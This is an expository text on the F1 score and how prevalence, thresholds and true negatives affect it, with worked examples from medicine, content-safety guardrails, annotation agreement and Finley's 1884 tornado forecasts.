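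The figure of 0.325 depends heavily on the assumption that classifiers are evenly spread. When Piérard and colleagues considered only classifiers whose false positive rate is below the prevalence and whose recall is above it, as they expect of entrants in a competition, F1 approached the halfway point only as prevalence approached 1. Even so, it always agreed with the halfway ranking on at least 88% of disputed pairs. If prevalence varies from one classifier's results to the next and every confusion matrix is equally likely, F1 is exactly halfway. In the 53 real videos described in the previous section, prevalence predicted the best β poorly. That figure is therefore not a useful rule for when to trust F1. The limits are more dependable because they follow from the formula and require no assumption about which classifiers exist.

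Choosing β without regard to prevalence can also leave precision or recall with no influence on a ranking. In a competition to identify ruptured brain aneurysms from X-ray images, 11 cases in 30 were positive, and the organisers ranked entries by F2 because they cared more about recall. Piérard and colleagues recovered the confusion matrices of 16 distinct results from the competition's records. Ranking these results by F2 gave exactly the same order as ranking them by recall, so precision had no effect.

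### Do recall and the false positive rate stay fixed?

The calculations so far assume that t and f stay constant while q changes. This assumption holds, apart from chance variation, when someone removes positives from a test set at random. It is less safe when a classifier is applied to a new clinic, country or group of users, because whatever makes positives rarer there may also change what the positives and negatives are like.

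Medicine has the most evidence on this. Across 6,909 studies of diagnostic accuracy, sensitivity (recall) and specificity both varied with prevalence, although doctors often treat them as fixed properties of a test. The odds of detecting an ill patient were 1.47 times as high in the quarter of studies where the disease was most common as in the quarter where it was rarest, while the odds of clearing a healthy patient were only 0.47 times as high. Shifts of this size would raise a recall of 0.90 to 0.93 and a false positive rate of 0.05 to 0.10. In an earlier sample of 416 studies covering 23 tests, specificity also fell as prevalence rose, but recall showed no consistent change. The link with prevalence was statistically significant for 8 of the 23 tests.

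Recall and the false positive rate probably differ between settings because the mix of patients differs, which is known as the spectrum effect. A specialist clinic sees more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. Its healthy patients are there because a doctor suspected disease, so they are easier to mistake for ill ones. Prevalence itself is a less likely cause, since recall is calculated only from ill people and the false positive rate only from healthy ones.

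*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* illustrates this with a model in which people have the disease if a continuous trait is above a fixed cut-off. Lowering the population's average makes the disease rarer and leaves more of the remaining cases just above the cut-off, where tests tend to miss them, and more of the healthy people far below it. Recall therefore falls and specificity rises, and each varies by about 30% in the example. A test developed among hospital patients would miss a larger share of cases when used for screening in general practice, but raise fewer false alarms per healthy person.

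Recall and the false positive rate can change with prevalence, and this can have a large effect on F1. In studies of CT scans for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, prevalence ranged from 25% to 82%. Over that range, estimated recall rose from 0.69 to 0.98 and the false positive rate rose from 0.03 to 0.42. These values give an F1 of 0.775 at the lowest prevalence and 0.946 at the highest. If we use the high-prevalence recall and false positive rate in the formula with q = 0.25, F1 is 0.605. The calculated fall is about twice as large as the fall based on the estimates for each prevalence, because a false positive rate of 0.42 is too high for the lowest prevalence.

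Opitz, in *From Bias and Prevalence to Macro F1, Kappa, and MCC*, estimates precision on new, unlabelled data without assuming a constant false positive rate. The estimate is recall times the expected prevalence, divided by the share of items that the classifier flags, which we can observe by running it. If the expected prevalence is about 1% and the example classifier flags 5.85% of new items, its estimated precision is 0.90 × 0.01 / 0.0585, or 0.154. Its estimated F1 is 2 × 0.90 × 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0585), or 0.263.

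This still assumes that recall stays the same and requires a guess at the new prevalence. In the embolism example, using recall from the high-prevalence end would give an estimated precision of 1.26 at the low end. Precision cannot exceed 1, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. But wrong assumptions can also produce a plausible estimate, so labelling a sample of the new data is safer.

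### Recalculating F1 at a reference prevalence

If the only problem is that two datasets have different prevalences, we can recalculate both scores at the same one. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, call the results calibrated metrics. (Calibration more often means adjusting a classifier's scores so that they match real probabilities, which is a different matter.) They choose a reference prevalence q₀ and multiply the number of false positives by

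w = q(1 − q₀) / (q₀(1 − q)).

Calibrated F1 is then 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN). The weight w is the number of negatives per positive at the reference prevalence, divided by the number in the actual data. In the running example, with an actual prevalence of 0.10 and a reference prevalence of 0.01, w is 11. The 450 false positives count as 4,950, and F1 is 1,800 / 6,850, or 0.263, as in the first table.

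Siblini and colleagues tested calibrated F1 on a million artificial data points, using the best possible classifier for two overlapping classes. As they reduced prevalence from 0.5 to 0.001, ordinary F1 fell sharply while calibrated F1 barely changed. They also applied the same weighting to the area under the precision-recall curve for real card payments, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. The result closely matched the average from 1,000 random subsamples with the desired share of fraud. The formula can therefore replace resampling, which takes more work and varies with which items are randomly dropped.

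Calibrated F1 is useful for monitoring. If a fraud detector's ordinary F1 drops during a month with little fraud, the cause could be a worse detector or just the lower share of fraud. Calibrated F1 can be used to tell which, provided that the frauds and the honest payments are otherwise similar to those of earlier months. Siblini and colleagues suggest different reference values for different purposes, such as the historical average for monitoring, a figure agreed in advance for a client contract, and the lowest prevalence expected in use for a system about to go live.

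The choice of reference prevalence can change how models rank as well as their scores. Siblini and colleagues ranked 30 models on each of about 600 datasets, using several measures. Most of the datasets were fairly balanced, and on those the measures largely agreed, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.81 between any two. On the four datasets with fewer than 1% positives, agreement was much weaker. Precision-based measures recalculated at a prevalence of 0.5 ranked models more like the AUROC than like the uncalibrated versions of the same measures. Because the reference prevalence can determine which classifier ranks first, Siblini and colleagues advise keeping it close to the real one unless there is a reason not to.

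On any one dataset, calibrated F1 ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary F-beta score with β² = 1/w. For ranking, recalculating the running example at a prevalence of 0.01 is equivalent to using a β of 0.30, which strongly favours precision, while recalculating it at 0.5 is equivalent to using a β of 3, which strongly favours recall. Choosing q₀ therefore means choosing how much false alarms matter.

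A prevalence of 0.5 is no more neutral than any other, although some authors have treated it as neutral. Opitz describes a version of calibration that gives every class the same prevalence, and an older "skew-insensitive" F1, 2t/(1 + t + f), does the same for two classes. In the 53 videos, this version agreed with the halfway ranking on the order of disputed pairs only 57% of the time on average, compared with 78% for ordinary F1. The halfway ranking is a questionable target, for the reasons given in the previous section, but the result shows that removing the influence of prevalence does not produce an even balance between precision and recall.

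Research on the inner workings of language models has recently used calibrated F1. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a recognisable concept, but nobody labels the features during training. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled them using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag posts by topic. They treated each feature as a classifier that flags a post if the feature is active on a large enough share of the post's words or word fragments. For every combination of feature and tag, they calculated F1 at a range of thresholds for this share and kept the highest value.

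Some tags are far more common than others, so ordinary F1 would have favoured matches with common tags. Jørgensen and Hansen used calibrated F1 to compare the tags as if they were all equally common. They first considered a reference prevalence of 0.5 but found that it worked badly, and settled on 0.001 after a few rounds of manual tuning. For a tag that appears on 1% of posts, a reference prevalence of 0.5 makes each false positive count about a hundredth as much as in ordinary F1, while 0.001 makes it count ten times as much.

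Jørgensen and Hansen's explanation is that users often leave out tags for topics they mention only in passing. A feature for "Europe" might be active on a post about applying for a PhD that mentions Europe once, and this counts as a false positive because the tag is missing. A low reference prevalence favours strict thresholds, so a feature has to be active through much of a post to count as a match. They support this explanation with a simulation but describe it as a hypothesis.

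Jørgensen and Hansen checked the labels by artificially activating a feature and having another language model judge whether the resulting text was about the labelled concept. The labels mostly passed, including on four sites and one layer of the model that were not used in the tuning. This is good evidence for the whole procedure, which also includes other filters, but not for 0.001 in particular. That number is a strictness setting, not an estimate of how common any topic is, and they chose it because it gave good results.

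Calibration also cannot make up for a lack of data. In their simulation, calibrated F1 varied widely with fewer than about 40 positives, and they excluded tags with fewer than 50 posts. With ten positives, one more miss lowers recall by 0.10, whatever the reference prevalence.

Calibrated F1 makes scores comparable between datasets that differ only in prevalence. The user still has to choose the reference prevalence and the relative weight of false positives and false negatives, and to check that recall and the false positive rate stay the same when prevalence changes.

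### An example from content safety

The difference between test data and real use matters for guardrails, classifiers that check requests to an AI system, or its replies, for harmful content. Harmful requests may be a large share of a benchmark but a tiny share of ordinary traffic.

Guardrail benchmarks commonly report F1. *TRACE* (2026) interprets a high F1 as a sign that a guardrail blocks unsafe content and lets safe content through. Whether that interpretation holds depends on the class mix, because a guardrail that blocked everything would also score high if most items were unsafe.

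These benchmarks also report the quantities needed to recalculate F1 for a different share of positives. *Poly-Guard* (2025) scores guardrails by recall, false positive rate and F1, and *TRACE* replaces recall with the false negative rate, which is one minus recall. Readers can also use recall (t), the false positive rate (f) and F1 to calculate the ratio of negatives to positives, k = (2t/F1 − 1 − t)/f.

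Suppose a guardrail has a recall of 0.90, a false positive rate of 0.05 and an F1 of 0.923 on a benchmark. The rearranged formula shows that the benchmark must have equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. If one request in 1,000 is harmful in actual use, the guardrail's F1 falls to 0.035, and it blocks about 55 harmless requests for every harmful one it catches.

Guardrails with the same F1 on a benchmark can also perform very differently in use. For example, two guardrails could both have an F1 of 0.90 on balanced data, one with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.10, the other with a recall of 0.83 and a false positive rate of 0.02. When one request in 1,000 is harmful, their F1 scores are 0.018 and 0.076. In general, if two classifiers have the same F1 on the same data, the one with the lower false positive rate has the higher F1 at every lower prevalence.

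*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a new guardrail had a lower false positive rate than a rival called ARBITER, and about the same F1, on a test of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. If both guardrails' recall and false positive rates carried over to ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are rarer, the new guardrail would have a clearly higher F1.

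The false positive rates probably would not carry over to ordinary use. Harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful are harder to recognize as harmless than everyday questions, so a rate measured on them is likely to be too high, and an F1 score recalculated from it too low. A sample of real traffic would give a better estimate, but at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 it would take about 100,000 requests to find 100 harmful ones.

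All these recalculations also keep the threshold fixed. Raising it when positives are rare would remove many false alarms but lower recall somewhat, and could recover part of the lost F1. Guardrail users cannot always do this. *Poly-Guard* points out that many commercial services return only a verdict, without a score.

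## Which threshold gives the highest F1 score?

When a classifier's scores are calibrated probabilities, its F1 is highest at a threshold equal to half the best F1 it can reach. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved this in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. Scores are calibrated when each score equals the fraction of items with that score that are positive, so 30% of the items with a score of 0.3 are positive.

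F1 is 2TP divided by the sum of the number of flagged items and the number of positives. Flagging one more item, with probability p of being positive, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. If F1 is currently x/y, its new average value is (x + 2p)/(y + 1), which is higher only if 2p is greater than x/y. Flagging the item therefore raises F1 on average only if p is more than half the current F1.

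You can find the maximum by starting with the most probable item and working downwards until the next probability is below half the F1 reached so far. Suppose five items have probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 2.2 expected positives.

| Items flagged | Probability of the last one | Expected true positives | F1 from expected counts | Half of that F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 / 3.2 = 0.563 | 0.281 |
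| 2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 / 4.2 = 0.714 | 0.357 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 3.8 / 5.2 = 0.731 | 0.365 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 4.2 / 6.2 = 0.677 | 0.339 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 / 7.2 = 0.611 | 0.306 |

Flagging the third item raises F1 because its probability, 0.4, is above 0.357, which is half the F1 from flagging the first two. Flagging the fourth would lower F1 because its probability, 0.2, is below 0.365, which is half the F1 from flagging the first three. The best F1 is therefore 0.731, and half of it lies between the lowest probability flagged (0.4) and the highest left out (0.2).

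Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the best threshold is never above 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 maximises accuracy but is usually too strict for F1. Here it would flag two items and give an F1 of 0.714. The loss is small because the item it wrongly leaves out has a probability of 0.4, which is close to the best threshold. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (Chzhen, 2019) shows that each wrong decision lowers F1 in proportion to the distance between the item's probability and the best threshold.

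Chzhen also extends the rule to other values of β. The best threshold is the highest possible F-beta score divided by 1 + β², so for F2 it is a fifth of that score. For the five items, F2 is highest, at 0.820, when the classifier flags four of them, which gives a threshold of 0.164.

Each F1 score in the table is one expected count divided by another, which is not quite the same as the average F1 over all the ways the five items could turn out. If the items are independent, that average is 0.704 for two flagged items, 0.707 for three and 0.652 for four, so three is still narrowly the best. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2012) prove in *Optimizing F-Measures* that the two calculations lead to almost the same F1 on large test sets. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers* (2013) reports that methods that assume independence can do very badly in the worst case, but Ye and colleagues cite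 experiments on real datasets in which such methods did at least as well as the alternatives.

### Why a useless classifier should flag everything

As the previous section showed, a rule that ignores information about the items gets its highest F1 by flagging everything, which scores 2q/(1 + q) at prevalence q. The half-of-F1 rule gives the same result. A classifier that has learned nothing gives every item the probability q, which is always above half that score, so every item is flagged.

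A threshold close to zero does little harm when the classifier predicts only one label, because the F1 is low when positives are rare, so nobody would use the classifier. It does more harm when a system assigns many labels and its developers maximise macro-F1, the average of the labels' separate F1 scores. Each label then gets its own threshold, which is close to zero for a label that the system cannot predict.

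Lipton and colleagues ran into this problem with a system that tagged biomedical articles with terms from a 26,853-term vocabulary, using only their titles and abstracts. When they chose thresholds to maximise macro-F1, the system assigned some very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test documents. The best F1 for "Platypus" was 0.0005, with a threshold of 0.0002, while "Humans" had a best F1 of 0.916 and a threshold of 0.458. Never assigning "Platypus" would have lowered the macro-F1 by less than 0.00000002.

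Micro-F1 pools the counts for all labels before calculating one score, so the same threshold applies to every label. If the best micro-F1 is 0.6, the system assigns a label only when its probability is at least 0.3. It therefore never assigns a rare label that it cannot predict, whereas maximizing macro-F1 with the same probabilities would assign that label to every document.

Macro-F1 also rewards progress on rare labels more than progress on common ones. Suppose a system has two labels, with prevalences of 0.5 and 0.1, and flags every item for both. Predicting the common label perfectly would raise its macro-F1 from 0.42 to 0.59, while doing so for the rare label instead would raise it to 0.83.

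If all labels share one threshold, the system cannot set an extreme threshold for a single label. *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports* (2026) describes a method that generates several candidate reports for each input and accepts a finding if enough of them support it. The required number of supporting reports is the same for all fourteen labels, and the experimenters choose one number to maximise macro-F1 and another to maximise micro-F1.

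### The exchange rate that F1 implies

Among items with probability p, there are (1 − p)/p false positives for every true positive. At the best threshold, p is half the best F1, so this ratio equals 2/F1 − 1, the number of false positives per additional true positive that keeps F1 constant. For the five items, the ratio is 1.74.

The rate works like a fixed price. Let F be the best attainable F1. No choice of flagged items can make 2TP larger than F times the number of flagged items plus positives, and only the best choice makes the two equal. Since the number of positives is fixed, the best choice is also the one that maximises

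(2 − F) × TP − F × FP.

Each true positive has weight 2 − F and each false positive has weight −F. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification*, for a family of measures that are ratios of the four counts.

The threshold that maximizes F1 is half the classifier's best F1 score, so it depends on the classifier and not on the harms of errors. If users judge a missed positive to be c times as harmful as a false alarm, they should flag every item whose probability of being positive is above 1/(1 + c), whichever classifier they use. But if they maximize F1, replacing a classifier whose best score is 0.5 with one whose best score is 0.9 would raise the threshold from 0.25 to 0.45, even if the harms stayed the same.

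The rate also changes with prevalence, because the best F1 does. Suppose a classifier sorts items into four groups, and the share of each class that falls into each group stays the same when prevalence changes.

| Score | Share of positives | Share of negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 50% | 0.1% |
| High | 30% | 1% |
| Medium | 15% | 10% |
| Low | 5% | 88.9% |

Applying the prevalence formula from the previous section to each possible cut-off gives the following results.

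| Prevalence | Scores to flag for the best F1 | Best F1 | Half of it | False positives accepted per extra true positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Medium and above | 0.922 | 0.461 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | High and above | 0.843 | 0.421 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | Very high | 0.625 | 0.313 | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | Very high | 0.400 | 0.200 | 4.0 |

As positives become rarer, the threshold with the highest F1 allows more false positives for each extra true positive, but the classifier flags fewer items because their probabilities of being positive fall much faster than the threshold. For example, a medium score means a probability of 0.60 on balanced data but only 0.015 at a prevalence of 0.01. At that prevalence, the cut-off that was best on balanced data would give an F1 of 0.147, while choosing the cut-off again raises it to 0.625.

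The threshold that gives the highest F1 can be the wrong one for the user. At a prevalence of 0.01, also flagging the "high" group would add 3.3 false alarms for each extra positive found. That would lower F1, but it is worthwhile if a missed positive is more than 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm.

### Why no fixed threshold is always best

The best threshold for F1 depends on all the items the classifier has to judge. In the five-item example, flagging the item with a probability of 0.4 raised F1. If the other four items each had a probability of 0.95 instead, flagging only those four would give an F1 of 0.927. Flagging the fifth as well would lower it to 0.913, because 0.4 is less than half of 0.927.

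Lewis made this point in 1995 about text classifiers that work without human supervision. According to Christen and colleagues, he had in mind news feeds and email, which change over time. His example showed that no fixed probability threshold maximises F when the distribution of scores is unknown. *Thresholding a Ranked List* explains the result with a document that has a 50% chance of being relevant, which should be flagged or not depending on how many other documents are more likely to be relevant. For F1, the example needs a lower probability, such as the 0.4 above, because flagging an independent item with a 50% chance of being relevant never lowers the expected score.

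Each collection of documents has a best threshold, but it differs between collections. This is a problem for a filter that has to classify each message as it arrives, before the rest have arrived. Fixing the harm ratio c avoids this problem because the threshold, 1/(1 + c), is then the same for every message.

If the mix of items is stable, unlabelled data are enough to find the threshold, provided the items' probabilities are accurate. Chzhen shows that two totals are equal only at this threshold. The first is the sum of the amounts by which items' probabilities exceed the threshold, and the second is the threshold multiplied by the sum of all the probabilities. For the five items, both totals are 0.80 at a threshold of 0.365. Chzhen also finds that estimating the probabilities is the harder part, and that extra unlabelled data do not speed up learning beyond what the labelled data allow.

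### Choosing the threshold from labelled data

Developers often try many thresholds on labelled data and keep the one with the highest F1. This also works for scores that are not probabilities. Ye and colleagues prove that if a score ranks items in the same order as their true probabilities, some threshold on that score reaches the best possible F1.

Tuning the threshold can also compensate for inaccurate probabilities. On one artificial dataset, where the highest achievable F1 was 0.977, decisions calculated from a logistic regression's probabilities scored 0.678. Tuning the same model's threshold on the training data raised the score to 0.893. For rare classes in small datasets, where there are few positives to tune on, calculating decisions from a good model's probabilities worked better than tuning.

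If developers choose the threshold on the same test set they use to report F1, the reported score is too high, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse and show that F1 is particularly prone to it when positives are rare.

Suppose a useless classifier gives random scores to 5,000 items, 50 of them positive. Flagging everything is the best policy and has an F1 of 0.0198. But if at least one of the 50 top-scoring items happens to be positive, a threshold that flags only those 50 items has an F1 of at least 0.02. The chance of this is about 40%, but on new data the same threshold would have an F1 of about 0.01.

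More data helps slowly. Lipton and colleagues calculate that a threshold that flags only the top item keeps the same small chance of beating the flag-everything policy until the dataset has about 1/q² items, where q is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.001, that is a million items. Ye and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gap between measured and true F1 that is roughly proportional to 1/(q√n) for n items, so keeping the same limit when positives are ten times rarer takes about a hundred times as much data.

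The remedy is to choose the threshold on other data. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) describes doing this within cross-validation for a system that detects bicuspid aortic valves, a heart defect. The developers tried thresholds in steps of 0.001 using only the training part of each fold, and applied the best one once to the held-out part. If several tied, they took the lowest, which favours recall. This method removes the bias but not the noise. According to the paper, the chosen threshold may vary from fold to fold in small groups of patients.

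### When moving the threshold is not enough

A threshold only splits a model's ranking of the items in two, so tuning it cannot correct a wrong ranking. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) shows this with 100,000 artificial examples on which the best possible F1 was 0.675. Before tuning, the highest F1 among the classifiers was 0.580. Tuning the threshold raised two types of support vector machine to 0.675, but logistic regression reached only 0.565 because its ranking was too far from the correct one.

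Mao and colleagues address this limitation with their METRO algorithms. The usual method estimates probabilities first and then picks a threshold, which is sound if the model can represent the true probabilities. A simpler model, such as one that separates the classes with a straight line, can only approximate them, and the best line for F1 can point in a quite different direction from the line that ordinary training finds. METRO instead trains the model with the error weights that F1 implies. These weights depend on the best F1 that this type of model can reach, which is unknown before training, so the algorithms have to search for it. In their experiments, METRO outperformed earlier methods.

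*When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves that no rule can have a higher F1 than the best threshold on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common an item's characteristics are among positives than among negatives. For any given recall, a threshold on this ratio gives the lowest possible false positive rate, and F1 rises with recall and falls with the false positive rate. The proof also helps to explain what rebalancing the training data can achieve.

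Adding copies of the positives to the training data multiplies every item's odds of being positive by the same factor, so the ranking of the items doesn't change. If a model already ranks the items correctly, the copies cannot raise the highest F1 it can reach at any threshold. They can raise its F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5, but lowering the threshold would do the same without retraining.

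## When is the number of true negatives irrelevant?

"F1 ignores true negatives" can mean four different things:

- TN does not appear in the formula.
- The score stays the same when someone adds negatives that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged.
- Users gain nothing from a correct rejection.
- Nobody can count the correct rejections, because there is no definite set of negatives.

The formula for F1 leaves out true negatives, but that doesn't show that they are hard to count or unimportant. The formula is the same whether the negatives are web pages or healthy patients, yet healthy patients are easy to count and benefit from a correct negative result.

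### Leaving TN out of the formula

On a fixed test set, leaving out TN discards no information, because TN follows from FP. We can even put TN into the formula for F1. Because 2TP + FP + FN equals N + TP − TN, where N is the total number of items,

F1 = 2TP / (N + TP − TN).

In the running example this is 1,800 / (10,000 + 900 − 8,550), which is 0.766 as before. Conversely, the usual formula for accuracy contains TN, but accuracy can also be written without it, as 1 − (FP + FN)/N.

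The measures differ mainly in how much weight they give to false positives. The table shows how many extra false positives would cancel out one extra true positive in the running example, which has 1,000 positives and 9,000 negatives.

| Measure | TN in the usual formula? | False positives that cancel one extra true positive |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | No | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | Yes | 1 |
| F1 | No | 1.6 |
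| Youden's J | Yes | 9 |

Accuracy and Youden's J both include true negatives, but accuracy is stricter about false positives than F1, while J is much more lenient. For J, the number of extra false positives that cancel out one extra true positive is always the ratio of negatives to positives.

On a fixed test set, whether correct rejections have any value makes little difference to how a user ranks classifiers. Suppose a user gains v from each correct rejection and loses c from each false positive. With M negatives, the total from the negatives is v(M − FP) − cFP, or vM − (v + c)FP. Since vM is the same for every classifier, v and c affect the ranking only through their sum, which is the difference in value between rejecting a negative and flagging it. A user with v = 1 and c = 0 therefore ranks classifiers exactly as a user with v = 0 and c = 1 does.

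The value of true negatives matters more when someone is deciding whether to use a classifier at all, and it depends on what would happen without it. If nobody would issue tornado warnings without the forecaster, correctly forecasting a quiet day changes nothing. But if surgeons would otherwise operate on every patient with a suspicious lump, each true negative spares someone an operation.

### Adding negatives to the test set

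A measure can depend on the number of true negatives (TN) even if TN does not appear in its formula. In *On the Suitability of Numerical Performance Measures for Class Imbalance Problems*, García, Sánchez and Mollineda checked whether 13 measures change when only TN changes, using a test that Sokolova and Lapalme had applied in 2009. Only recall, precision and F1 stayed the same.

García and colleagues criticize F1 for ignoring true negatives, because they think a robust measure should respond to any change in the confusion matrix. That standard seems too strict, because a measure that responds to true negatives is easy to inflate by adding easy negatives to the test set.

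True-negative invariance is compatible with the earlier finding that F1 falls as positives become rarer. For example, a classifier with 90 true positives, 10 false negatives, 10 false positives and 90 true negatives has an F1 of 0.90. Adding 9,900 negatives lowers the prevalence from 50% to about 1%.

| Test set | FP | TN | False positive rate | F1 | Youden's J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
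| Original | 10 | 90 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| 9,900 added, none flagged | 10 | 9,990 | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.998 |
| 9,900 added, 1% flagged | 109 | 9,891 | 0.011 | 0.602 | 0.889 | 0.988 |
| 9,900 added, 10% flagged | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.100 | 0.151 | 0.800 | 0.900 |

F1 stays at 0.90 if the classifier rejects all the new negatives, and drops to 0.151 if it flags 10% of them, as it did with the original ones. Prevalence affects F1 through the number of false positives per actual positive. Although prevalence is the same in both cases, this number stays at 0.1 in the first and rises to 10 in the second.

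Adding negatives therefore leaves F1 unchanged if the number of false positives stays the same, and leaves J unchanged if the false positive rate stays the same. Which property is more useful depends on where the new negatives come from. If a developer adds thousands of easy cases, the unchanged F1 is the better guide, because the classifier has not improved. If the classifier is applied to a population with the same kinds of negatives but fewer positives, the unchanged J correctly shows that it separates the classes as well as before, and the lower F1 correctly reflects that most of its alarms are now false.

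F1 can closely follow performance on the negatives. García and colleagues simulated 130 classifier outputs at each of five prevalences between 5% and 25%, and found a strong correlation between F1 and specificity. F1 leaves out TN, but it includes false positives, which are numerous when negatives are common.

### Negatives that nobody can count

In some tasks the number of true negatives is undefined. Suppose two people mark every phrase in a text that names a disease. The true negatives are all the phrases neither person marked, but it is not obvious what counts as a phrase. A 1,000-word document contains 500,500 unbroken sequences of one or more words. If it has 50 sentences of 20 words each and phrases cannot cross sentence boundaries, it contains only 10,500. Limiting the length of a phrase would reduce the number further, and allowing phrases with gaps would increase it enormously.

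True negatives are also hard to count in images. A program that detects objects draws a box around each one, and a 640 by 480 pixel image contains about 24 billion possible boxes. Almost all of them are negatives, and many differ from a correct box by a single pixel. The traits that two species both lack, in the earlier example from Christen and colleagues, are just as hard to count.

We can count the negatives if we classify single words instead of phrases, or pixels instead of boxes (the image has 307,200 pixels). But this changes what we measure. A program that finds most of the words in every disease name, but never a complete name, would do well on words and fail on phrases.

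Another solution is to restrict the candidates. In one project, annotators marked statements that relate two concepts, such as a drug and a disease, and had to find the words that express the relation. *Constructing a semantic predication gold standard from the biomedical literature*, which describes the project, explains that if only verbs could qualify, the number of candidates in a sentence would be the number of verbs. The project allowed other words too, to keep coverage broad.

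### Why kappa approaches F1

Researchers who compare annotators usually prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. It is the amount by which the observed agreement exceeds chance agreement, divided by the largest possible excess. Calculating it requires TN, so it can't be calculated exactly when nobody can count the negatives. *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval* (Hripcsak and Rothschild, 2005) shows that kappa approaches F1 as the number of negatives grows, so F1 approximates kappa when the negatives are very numerous, even if their exact number is unknown.

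To see why, treat one annotator's marks as the truth and the other's as a classifier's output. If both had placed the same number of marks at random, they would have agreed on

e = (TP + FP)(TP + FN) / N

positives on average. The observed number of agreed positives exceeds this by TP − e. Since each annotator's totals are fixed, the number of agreed negatives exceeds its chance level by the same amount. The total excess is 2(TP − e). Perfect agreement would add the FP + FN disagreements to that excess, so

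kappa = 2(TP − e) / (2(TP − e) + FP + FN).

This is the F1 formula with the chance agreements subtracted from TP. If TN grows while the other three counts stay the same, N grows too, e shrinks towards zero, and kappa rises towards F1.

Evans (2025) demonstrates the convergence in *F-measure* with 227 agreed positives and 81 disagreements, 31 of one kind and 50 of the other. F1 is 0.849 regardless of the number of true negatives.

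| True negatives | Positives agreed by chance (e) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 142.9 | 0.675 |
| 1,992 | 31.1 | 0.829 |
| 39,992 | 1.8 | 0.848 |

We don't need an exact count of TN when it is large enough. Suppose two annotators each mark 30 phrases in the 1,000-word document and agree on 24, for an F1 of 0.800. Kappa is 0.799 if there are 10,500 candidate phrases, and 0.800 to three decimal places if there are 500,500. But if the annotators may mark only verbs, and the document has 100, we would expect nine agreements by chance and kappa would be 0.714.

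The ratio of the flagged share of all items to the recall is a quick guide to the size of the correction. It equals e/TP, the number of agreements expected by chance as a fraction of those observed. This ratio is 0.63 in the first row of Evans's example and 0.01 in the last.

F1 also has a clearer meaning for two annotators than for a classifier. Together, the annotators make 2TP + FP + FN marks, of which 2TP match a mark by the other annotator. F1 is therefore the share of marks that have a match, which Hripcsak and Rothschild call positive specific agreement. Swapping the annotators only swaps FP and FN, so F1 is the same whichever annotator's marks we treat as the truth.

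Annotation projects still use this argument. *RiCoRecA* (2026), a scheme for annotating recipes, uses F1 to compare two annotators with a third on 50 recipes. Its first reason is that the annotators tag sequences of words, for which there is no set of true negatives. Its second reason is that one item can have several labels, and kappa does not suit such tasks.

This reasoning is less secure when annotators choose from a list. In *Nominalization and Alternations in Biomedical Language*, a second annotator identified the arguments of 114 nouns formed from verbs. For "inhibition", the arguments are who or what inhibits and what is inhibited. The paper argues that chance agreement was essentially zero because the annotators could select any stretch of text and had many possible answers, including "absent argument" and "can't tell". But annotators can still agree by chance if they use a few of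 those answers most of the time. If both chose "absent argument" at random 40% of the time, they would agree on it in 16% of cases.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

Meteorologists have argued about true negatives since 1884. That spring, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast twice a day whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 regions east of the Rocky Mountains.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
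|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported that over 96% of the forecasts were correct. The geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct in 98.2% of cases. In a letter to *Science* that August, a writer who signed only as "G." wrote that "an ignoramus in tornado studies" could do about as well as Finley by this standard.

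Gilbert proposed leaving out the correct forecasts of no tornado and calculating TP / (TP + FP + FN), which equals F*. Charles Sanders Peirce proposed recall minus the false positive rate, which Youden rediscovered for medicine 66 years later. The Heidke score, which Doolittle described in 1888 and Heidke in 1926, is the same as kappa.

Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, tested several of these measures by deliberately making Finley's forecasts worse. Finley had forecast about twice as many tornadoes as occurred, so Stephenson removed 49% of the tornado forecasts at random. The table adds F1 to the comparison.

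| Measure | Finley | About half the warnings removed at random | Never forecasting a tornado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.982 |
| Gilbert's ratio (F*) | 0.228 | 0.159 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.371 | 0.275 | 0 |
| Heidke score (kappa) | 0.355 | 0.261 | 0 |
| Youden's J | 0.523 | 0.261 | 0 |

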